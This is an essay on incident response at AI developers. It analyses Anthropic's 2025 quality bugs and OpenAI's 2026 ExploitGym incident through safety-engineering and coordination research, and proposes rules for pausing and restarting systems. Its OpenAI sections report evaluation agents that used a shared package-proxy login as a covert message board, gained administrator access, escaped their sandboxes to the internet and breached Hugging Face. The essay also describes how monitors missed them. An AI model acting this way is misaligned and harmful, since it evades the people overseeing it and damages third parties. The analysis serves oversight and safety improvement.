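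Removing the workaround was a different kind of mistake. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the second bug, so more communication would not have revealed it. Knight Capital, by contrast, had a coordination failure, because its own systems had sent a warning in 97 emails that nobody read.

### Two groups change one system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, treats accidents as failures of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). A controller in her sense is any person, organisation or device that acts on a process, such as a pilot, an air traffic centre or an automatic throttle. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of what the process is doing now, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. A controller whose picture is wrong can give a harmful order while following every rule. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, adds that an accident can come from the way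 parts interact even when no part has failed. (STPA is a method of looking for such accidents before they happen.)

The method distinguishes four ways in which an order, or "control action", can be unsafe, which Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA*, sets out. With examples from AI and software, they are:

- Nobody gives an order that safety requires. Complaints rise and no one stops the rollout.
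- Someone gives an order that causes harm, as when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from their working servers.
- The order comes too early, too late or out of sequence. A team loosens a filter before the safer model has reached every server.
- The order stops too soon or stays in force too long. A commander lifts a freeze while some machines still run the faulty version.

A second controller makes all four more likely, because whenever one group changes the system, the other group's understanding of it becomes outdated. Leveson uses the term "overlap areas" for places where two controllers influence the same thing. She cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these areas were a small part of the operation.

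In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic on-board collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. One pilot followed the system and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both pilots had followed the same source, whichever it was.

AI developers also rely on a mixture of people and automatic controllers. An engineer may be moving requests away from a group of servers while load-balancing software sends more to it. An early sign of such a conflict is a change in a measurement that neither of the groups working on the system can explain from its own actions. Both should then stop making changes and compare what they have done. During a declared incident, a single operations lead prevents much of this conflict, but many overlaps occur before anyone has declared one. A shared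 log helps in those cases if both groups and their automated software record every change in it, with the time and the part of the system affected. Anthropic could have searched such a log for changes made on 29 August.

### Each group thinks the other will act

People who work together constantly guess what the others know. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) uses "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that make this possible. The idea comes from research on conversation, including *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Common ground lets a relay runner say just "stick" and have a teammate reach back for the baton. It weakens during any joint task as people see different data and interpret events differently, so they have to keep repairing it.

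One kind of breakdown recurred in the incidents studied. Person A believes that person B knows something. B doesn't know it, and doesn't realize they should, so B never asks. A takes B's silence as proof that B knows. A then interprets whatever B says using that false belief, and the misunderstanding grows until something surprising happens.

The psychologist Klein gives an example from his own office. He could not give a talk in Vienna, so his colleague Dave agreed to repeat one that Klein had given in Scotland. Klein asked an assistant to send Dave "the presentation", and she sent the slides. Klein had also meant the exercise handouts, which were in a separate file, and Dave did not know they existed. The day before Dave was due to leave, Klein stopped by to talk, noticed that Dave felt under pressure because he still had material to put together, and discovered the misunderstanding.

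The same assumption contributed to an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter planes shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. An officer on a radar plane thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controller responsible for the area north of that line thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. In another of Leveson's examples, a Titan/Centaur rocket went out of control because a tape of software settings contained wrong values. Nobody had tested the software with the real tape, since each testing group thought another was doing it.

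In an AI incident, the jobs most likely to be missed are those where teams' responsibilities meet, such as checking that a withdrawn model has also been removed from a cloud partner's platform like Amazon Bedrock. If people keep mentioning a job but nobody reports on it, it may have no owner. When the incident commander hears that "someone is looking at the Bedrock copy", they should ask who.

Klein and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy, having people repeat an order back, works well in general. The assistant would probably have repeated hers in enough detail only if she had been unsure about the handouts, and then she would have asked. They think it would have been better to tell her the purpose, which was for Dave to be able to run the same session in Vienna. A commander can also explain the purpose of an order. An engineer told to "roll back version 7" might change only the developer's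 own servers and report success. The engineer would have more reason to think of the partners if the order were "make sure no customer is still getting answers from version 7".

People should also announce when they stop helping. Klein and colleagues describe a usually unspoken agreement, the Basic Compact, in which everyone working on a joint task commits to keeping it coordinated. If a filter specialist returns to ordinary work without telling anyone, the incident team will keep assuming someone is watching the filter.

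Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) had difficulty applying the model of conversation behind this theory to a recording of abdominal surgery. Koschmann later questioned whether common ground is very useful for studying how people at work stay aware of each other. These criticisms matter for explaining exactly how two people come to understand each other, but the practical advice depends only on the claim that people often misjudge what their colleagues know. Klein's cases support that claim well enough, although they are illustrations and do not show how often it happens.

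### The team that receives a warning closes it

A team that gets a warning naturally asks whether its own part of the system is working. If it is, the team closes the ticket, and the person who sent the warning may think somebody has solved the problem.

Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami on which a warning was lost between control centres. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the first air traffic centre. The dispatcher was handling about 30 other flights and considered this one settled. But the next centre rejected the new route when the plane reached its airspace, and put the plane back on the old one. The captain agreed, assuming that the centre knew about the storms. The centre had incomplete weather information, and nobody told the dispatcher about the change. The plane had to circle south of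 the storms until it began to run low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to land.

Everyone in the story had made a reasonable decision given what they knew, but the new route was passed on without the reason for it. Information can be lost in a similar way inside one company. At OpenAI in 2026, the people leading a security response did not know what another team had seen weeks earlier.

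A developer should be suspicious when a closing note explains only part of a warning, or when the same complaint comes back soon after the ticket closes. The note should include what the team checked, what remains unexplained, and what new fact would reopen the case. Whoever raised the warning should receive the note and be able to object. Another team that later reverses a decision based on the warning should tell the people who made that decision, as the second air traffic centre should have told the dispatcher.

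No developer has time to do this for every complaint about a chatbot. A developer could reserve the procedure for warnings from its own staff and partners, and for groups of user complaints that share a symptom.

### Specialists classify the same event differently

In a flight-simulator study that Klein and colleagues retell, researchers gave an airline crew an unlikely problem, a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the plane harder to control, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

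An AI developer could lose time the same way if one faulty release caused problems that several teams handled separately. For example, a safety reviewer who has seen bad answers might ask an infrastructure engineer whether the service is healthy. The engineer sees that requests succeed and says yes. The reviewer files the bad answers as a model problem, support staff file the complaints under product quality, and the security team opens a case about one customer who has been sending strange prompts.

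Anthropic had roughly the opposite problem. Several separate faults were all reported vaguely as "worse answers", and the engineers had to tell them apart. Either way, the label makes cases harder to compare. If several open cases have different categories but began at about the same time, or involve the same model version, someone should read them side by side.

The best protection is to write down what people observed before deciding what kind of event it is. Any specialist can use a note such as "Thai characters in English answers, TPU servers, since 25 August", but "quality complaint" is too vague to help any of them. Staff should also ask colleagues for observations instead of conclusions. The captain, for example, would have learned more by asking whether one wing felt lighter.

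### A repair removes the symptom and the clue

Stopping the harm first is usually right, but a successful repair often removes the best evidence of the cause. Restarting a server may clear both the fault and the server's memory, and users stop reporting a problem once they no longer see it.

Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 hid the fault in the shortcut for about eight months, so engineers had nothing to investigate. They then removed the workaround in the same deployment that introduced a rewrite of the token-selection code. They had a small program that reproduced the known arithmetic problem, but it could not have revealed a second fault elsewhere.

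Sometimes responders sense that something is wrong because a repair works and none of them can say why. They should then save a failing example and write down what the repair changes. For a temporary fix, they should also record the theory behind it, so that a later engineer knows what to test before removing it.

It is better to remove the fix in a staged release that contains no other changes. Anthropic's hidden bug appeared only with certain models and request batch sizes, so a short canary could still have missed it. But if complaints had then begun, the engineers would have had only one change to suspect.

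### Coordination uses up the responders' time

All these remedies require the people with the least time to spare to write notes, read logs and talk to each other. Laura Maguire, who studied software engineers for her doctorate at Ohio State University, calls the extra mental effort and delay of working together the cognitive cost of coordination.

She spent two summers with teams at IBM that keep important internal services running. Maguire (2019), in *Controlling the Cognitive Costs of Coordination During Incident Response*, explains that she observed responders, interviewed them and read their chat records. Her full study covered 62 incidents at four organisations over three years, as she describes in a conference talk, Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep large online services running.)

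Her 2019 ACM Queue article describes an incident that illustrates the load. At 9:22 one morning a user asked whether anyone else was getting errors, and within minutes 40 others had confirmed it. By 9:23 five engineers were reading logs. In less than seven minutes the responders had come up with eight theories and ruled out five. Within ten minutes the group had grown to ten responders, and they had also contacted the 4,700 users in their chat channel and asked three other services' support teams for help.

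To call in even one more person, someone has to work out which skill is missing, find out who has it and is awake, reach them, give them access to the tools and tell them what has happened so far. Klein and colleagues also point to the time people spend waiting for others to finish, and the effort they waste on an old direction before they hear about the new one.

Several hundred people can be reading a chat channel during an incident, which lets specialists follow events and join when needed. But newcomers also ask for explanations, and the engineers doing the diagnosis then move to a private channel where they can think. Managers often treat this as a breach of discipline. Maguire thinks it is a reasonable way to cope, and that companies should allow small groups while making sure their findings get back to everyone else. A developer that sees private channels appearing should take them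 as a sign that the main one now takes too much effort to use.

The easiest countermeasure is probably a short summary at the top of the incident document, with the current theory, the theories already ruled out and the next planned change. One person should keep it up to date and brief newcomers, so that the engineers don't have to. During space-shuttle flights, NASA's mission control also reduced the load by letting off-duty staff listen in on the controllers' voice channels, so that they could be ready to help without interrupting anyone.

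### Would more central command help?

Giving the incident commander more power would help with some of these failures, particularly conflicting orders. Both pilots obeying one authority would have prevented the 2002 collision. *Because coordination is expensive*, a post on the Surfing Complexity blog, describes incident managers as a deliberate way to handle the burden of communication, which becomes acute during an incident. Engineers in the middle of a diagnosis do this work badly, so someone else has to do it.

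But a common superior doesn't help if they are too far from the work. In both the helicopter shootdown and the loss of the Titan rocket, the groups that misunderstood each other were under one authority, but Leveson points out that it was far above them in the organisation. Likewise, an AI developer's chief executive is in charge of both the security team and the release team, but will rarely know that they are about to change the same filter.

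In Maguire's account, a commander close to the work must follow the technical details well enough to anticipate trouble while also keeping track of everyone's tasks, and too much attention to either harms the other. She thinks central command works when events are slow or familiar and few people are involved. As an incident speeds up, the commander becomes a bottleneck. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about relay races, where the coach trains the runners and sets their order but would only confuse them by trying to tell them when to pass the baton.

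Suppose ten responders each need a decision every 15 minutes, and each decision takes the commander two minutes. The commander then has 40 decisions to make each hour, which would take 80 minutes. If responders need approval only for changes to the live system, and those make up a quarter of the decisions, the commander spends 20 minutes an hour on them and has time to think. In Leveson's terms, having the commander make every decision reduces the number of conflicting orders but increases the number that come too late.

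Maguire told an audience in 2020 that incident command can slow down the repair of an outage. She concludes more moderately in *How Many Is Too Much* that incident command should be "A role, not THE role". Her evidence is better than most because she watched real incidents and did not rely only on companies' own reviews. But she did not compare similar incidents with and without a commander, so her study cannot show how much time command saves or adds. By 2020 she also worked for Jeli, which develops incident-management products.

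In an AI incident, the commander should probably control the few actions through which people can disrupt each other's work, mainly changes to the live system, and settle disputes about priorities. Specialists should be free to investigate, form small groups and call in colleagues without asking first. Maguire (2023), in *An Organizational Response to Incidents*, notes that most people in a response are following someone else's direction, and argues that a company gains a lot by making all of them better at following. For example, an engineer who reports an unexplained change without waiting to be asked saves the commander from having to find it.

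Stronger incident command would have done little to help Anthropic in the first three weeks of August 2025, because its evaluations couldn't detect the routing fault and nobody had opened an investigation. It might have helped on 29 August if a commander had asked for a list of that day's changes and frozen all other changes.

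## What went wrong in OpenAI's response before the Hugging Face attack?

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, which had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from communicating with each other and reaching the internet, but they found ways to do both and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

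OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The evaluations either carried on or restarted within days. The people who led the July response did not know what their colleagues had seen.

Most of the details come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, so the company is the main witness to its own mistakes.

### The test and its controls

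The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the classifiers that normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses for its products.

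Those safeguards probably matter a lot. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software. The case is more useful as evidence of how a developer's staff handle warnings, because some of the same people may have to respond when a public product goes wrong.

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many of the research jobs shared one Artifactory login.

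OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI acknowledges they did not run on these evaluations. Staff had to rely on ordinary security tools, which look for odd activity on networks and accounts. Those tools raised alerts before the attack.

### Late May: one team sees forbidden activity

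Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since 12 May and first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping the runs.

The shared login let agents write notes without bypassing any control, so the message board would not have set off an alarm. The internet access was a clear breach. The team could presumably have reported it, but its members may not have thought of it as an incident, though this is a guess because the report gives no reasons. Models in training often find shortcuts, and OpenAI describes patching them as a constant effort, so a researcher could easily have taken this for one more.

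Training continued while OpenAI waited, so the model that later led the attack trained with the message board and internet access available. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels and probably made it more likely to think of using the message board during the evaluation. Stopping early might have produced a different model as well as closing the gap in the controls.

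### 27 June: staff find the source and let the test run

On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a scan for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The alert had reached people who could investigate, and they had found the right source. But they seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. Responders found evidence of that access only in July.

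The advice had some basis. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a scan may have looked like a normal side effect of the test, and the researchers would have lost results if the run had been stopped. But the agents were supposed to stay in their sandboxes and work separately. Once the responders knew a test was causing the scan, they still had to find out whether the test was under control.

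Short of stopping the run, they could also have disconnected it from Artifactory, or let it finish and held back new runs. Disconnecting it was technically possible, since OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how they weighed these points. The report also omits who received the advice and who made the final decision. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else decided, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation, who had the most to lose if it was stopped.

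The agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until it failed. The technical report mentions the 27 June decision, but OpenAI's 26 August blog post leaves it out.

### 5 July: an outage becomes a security incident

Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, according to OpenAI's timeline. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

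A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the incident opened. Over the two days, staff removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the known way in and limited the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory.

The response repaired one damaged service quickly and fairly carefully. But its leaders did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The late-May team had seen both the message board and the internet access. The 27 June responders, who had investigated the message board only eight days earlier, apparently knew about it too, though OpenAI's report may describe their findings with some hindsight. If they did know, the information did not reach the later group, even though both groups were handling security alerts.

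This gap probably affected the choice of repair. Someone who knew only about the outage and the takeover would have seen a vulnerable service, and the obvious remedy was to fix it. If they had also known what had happened in May, they would have seen that agents had been using the service to communicate for more than seven weeks, in both training and evaluations. Closing one route would have looked like a weak remedy, because the agents would probably look for another.

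OpenAI took much stronger measures on 20 July, when it blocked all outbound network access from these research jobs. It later removed Artifactory from them too. It could probably have taken both measures on 5 July if its leaders had known they had a reason to, though doing so would have hindered its research somewhat.

The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The saved storage presumably still held a copy, but the leaders evidently did not learn of it before the evaluations restarted.

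### 7 July: the evaluations restart

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its report does not say who approved the restart or what they checked first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed, which would have looked reassuring to anyone who saw the logs.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, through a flaw nobody at OpenAI knew about. The new controls had held for at most about a day after the restart.

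The responders repaired the route they knew about, but a safe restart also depended on whether agents could get out by any other route. They can't be blamed for missing an unknown flaw. However, OpenAI could have restarted a few tasks first and had someone watch the agents' network traffic, much as engineers use a canary for a release. Fewer agents would have needed longer to find the flaw, so this check might have failed, but it would have given staff a chance to see the renewed access before a full set of evaluations was running.

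### 8 to 20 July: Hugging Face finds the attack first

OpenAI reports no further alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents got back online. The agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The main problem in this period was measurement, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening. Hugging Face's own security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

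Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected its data. That was sensible, but OpenAI's staff between them knew enough to also ask whether OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Some had seen agents reach the internet in May, and others had dealt with the takeover of Artifactory less than two weeks earlier. Anyone who knew both facts, and knew that the cyber evaluations were running again, had reason to check OpenAI's traffic to Hugging Face. Many companies run AI agents, so the connection was far from obvious, but the check would probably have taken little effort.

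Hugging Face also had some of the evidence. On 20 July it told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI does not say in its report when Hugging Face first noticed the address.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to get an alert on 19 July. The alert came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own research systems, which the company says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

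Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert, and agents were still extending their access during that time. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

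Forlini also calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, which is fair for the days of the attack. Inadequate monitoring only partly explains what went wrong in the earlier weeks, because security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July and people investigated both.

### Finding every copy of the model

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it brought in teams from across the company, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Finding and stopping everything related to the model still took ten days.

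| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym completely and cut off the research jobs' outbound network access |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that all jobs using the model family had shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) related to the main model, and did the same for models derived from it |
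| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which was receiving little traffic |

It isn't clear why anything was left to stop on 25 July if every job had shut down by 23 July. The first count may have left out derived models or some of the training. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the research prototype, and a day later staff found the extra checkpoint.

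OpenAI's report does not link that checkpoint to any further harm. But a model with little traffic is easy to miss if staff look for the busiest jobs. To shut down a whole model family, a developer needs to have listed every running checkpoint, and every model trained from it, before an incident.

### Did having two response plans cause the failure?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes two separate incident plans that the company had in May 2026. The AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers many types of safety incident. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate and contain it, and staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The framework mentions the Cybersecurity Incident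 Response Plan only briefly, as covering some cybersecurity incidents that OpenAI may have to report.

One possible explanation is the split between AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. The late-May sighting looks like a matter for the AI safety plan, because the framework treats a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss-of-control risk. The alerts of June and July look like cybersecurity matters. If staff had handled them separately, no one would have seen them together. OpenAI gives this explanation some support by conceding that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories. It is also adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to the AI safety plan.

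But the theory is an inference, because OpenAI does not say which plan staff used in May, June or July. The late-May team may not have used either plan. They may also have doubted that the AI safety plan applied, because the framework's risk process covers publicly released models but covers internal models only in some cases. The plan itself has a broad scope.

The events of 27 June also count against the theory. The responders that day and the leaders of the July response were both handling monitoring alerts about the same service, yet the information did not pass from one group to the other. Merging the plans would not have fixed that, but a record of past alerts, searchable by service name, might have, if the July team had looked up "Artifactory" before approving a restart.

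### Warnings from employees

OpenAI's executives may have known about the weak monitoring before the attack. The New York Times reported in autumn 2026, in an article republished by DT Next, that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

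OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took any concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

The Times saw the messages, which are better evidence than memory alone, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees, who spoke anonymously. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. OpenAI later admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack, which matches the warning. If the report is accurate, that gap was at least partly a choice executives made under time pressure.

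The article does not show that executives knew about the message board, or that anyone overruled the responders on 27 June. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. These two were therefore the most likely to have had the power to order a stop, but they were not watching the alerts themselves. On-call staff may also have had that power.

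Researchers at an outside security company, Hacktron, described a similar reception. In July, they told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

David Robinson left OpenAI after working on safety transparency there for over three years. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. The July repair fits that description quite well, but his essay is about the company's culture and doesn't explain any of the decisions described here.

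### How far to trust the accounts

OpenAI worded its main admission differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have". It also conceded in the blog post that weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings contributed to the incident.

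"Should" seems the right word, at least for 27 June, when responders had an alert, a source and evidence that agents were using a shared service in ways OpenAI had not intended. Journalists used harsher wording than either version. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

An earlier response might not have prevented the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that ran after 7 July. If staff had stopped only the run they were looking at on 27 June, OpenAI might still have started the later ones. It needed to suspend the evaluations until it understood how the agents were communicating.

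OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports more precise figures that OpenAI later gave from a replay of the incident: the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they were likely to do well on it.

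The figures are also hard to match with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and Hugging Face's servers first leaked private information at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after the agents reached the internet would have given OpenAI about 76 hours' warning. The figure of "more than 30 hours" suggests OpenAI counted from a later escape, perhaps one on the night of 9 July. If so, the monitors may have missed the earlier access, or OpenAI may not have counted it as an escape.

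OpenAI staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but let the run continue. Better monitoring would have helped only if the people it alerted had decided differently, so OpenAI's new rules on when to pause matter as much as its new monitors.

In September, a model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Detecting a real incident is more convincing than detecting a replayed one, but DT Next reports that a later review found other cases that had gone undetected.

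The one early outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mostly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's response. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

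METR and Redwood took no payment for their work, which did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not confirm it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their work therefore can't establish what the late-May team reported or why the 27 June run continued. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

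CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's findings, but it was working for the company, and OpenAI says the outside experts were retained to assist its lawyers. An independent reviewer would need records that neither inquiry has made public, such as the on-call notes from 27 June, the late-May team's messages and the approval for the 7 July restart.

In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release, and the company no longer relied on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models. These changes address the weak controls but do not explain the decisions made in May, June and July.

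The chronology may also change. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese news report from October, describes a wider OpenAI review of about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity, which the company expected to take months. The timeline OpenAI published in August already begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to Artifactory. That was five weeks before any employee is known to have noticed anything.

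## Who should be able to stop a system, and who may restart it?

Someone at OpenAI let a suspicious evaluation continue in June 2026, and someone approved a restart in July, but the company's report does not name either person. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by writing down its decision rights, which state who may make each decision, such as pausing or restarting a system, without asking anyone else. It should let many people stop a system but very few restart it.

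A needless pause usually wastes some hours of work, and someone can end it once the mistake is clear, but restarting too early lets the harm resume, and some of that harm may be permanent. Whoever stops a system has just noticed something odd and can't yet know what it means. By the time anyone proposes a restart, investigators have had hours or weeks to look into the problem, so the developer can reasonably ask for evidence before allowing it.

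Separating the right to stop a system from the right to restart it also makes people more willing to stop it. An engineer who had to prove a system safe before it could run again would hesitate to pause it at night. For the same reason, managers shouldn't punish anyone who pauses a system in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

A developer with a public model could divide the rights like this:

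| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence needed | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a rollout, a job or an agent | Any on-call engineer, safety reviewer or security responder | A credible warning | Tell the incident commander, or declare an incident if there isn't one |
| Isolate a system from networks, tools or credentials | A security responder or the commander | Signs of an intruder, or of an agent outside its permitted area | Check what the isolation has broken |
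| Roll back | Whoever made the change, or the commander once an incident is declared | A recent change that probably caused the problem | Confirm the result with an independent measurement |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | The commander, after calling a named executive | Serious continuing harm that narrower measures cannot hold | Move customers to a fallback |
| Restore | A named executive who does not own the release, with the safety reviewers' written agreement | A tested repair and a list of what remains unknown | Return in stages, with a limit that triggers another pause |
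| Approve an exception to a freeze or gate | The commander, or safety reviewers if it weakens a safeguard | A reason the change cannot wait | Set an expiry date |

If the executive does not answer within ten minutes, the commander should be free to withdraw the model anyway, but the system should stay off until the executive who approves restarts has approved one. Small pauses need less approval. When a false alarm has stopped a single job, an on-call engineer who doesn't own the job can restart it after recording why the alarm was false.

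### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published rules for stopping its research models. They begin with automated monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.

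At OpenAI, the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment immediately. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the alert had counted as severe, staff would probably have had to pause the evaluation they let continue on 27 June. But OpenAI does not define "false alarm". Responders might use the term for an alert about something that never happened, or for real activity they consider a normal part of the test. Under the second definition, staff could have let the June run continue.

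The rule also doesn't specify what happens if the three teams disagree. Presumably one unconvinced team is enough for a pause, since the alert is then not conclusively false. It would help if OpenAI made this explicit.

The two 30-minute periods add up to about an hour between detection and a pause. That is much shorter than the five and a half hours it took on 19 July, but it is still a long time for an agent that is already on the internet.

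All this applied to research. On 18 August, OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. It also required monitoring whenever its upcoming model Astra used tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

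The paging and the 30-minute rule were in force in August, according to OpenAI. Other parts were still promises, although the report lists them under the heading "Changes made":

- OpenAI was building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time.
- It was building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task.
- It was writing severity triggers, which would fix the response to behaviour such as evading a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission.
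- It intended to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. The report lists these decisions without assigning them to anyone.

### What changed by December

In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The bigger change to how the company stops systems came on 9 November, when it announced a central off switch for research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

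Control Room gives every research job an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number still has permission, and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. There is a 35-second delay because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission to handle the volume of requests. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the switch outside the jobs' code because researchers constantly change that code, which would make a safeguard inside it unreliable. Each job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run.

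Control Room also stops everything if it fails. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this already applied to research on frontier models and would cover the rest within days. It also describes a monitoring model that can order a stop without waiting for a person.

By 18 November, work on a model in training stopped automatically if monitoring detected that the model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The August promise was for a stop after any unanswered page. The automatic stop goes further because it does not wait for staff to miss a page, but it covers only one kind of event.

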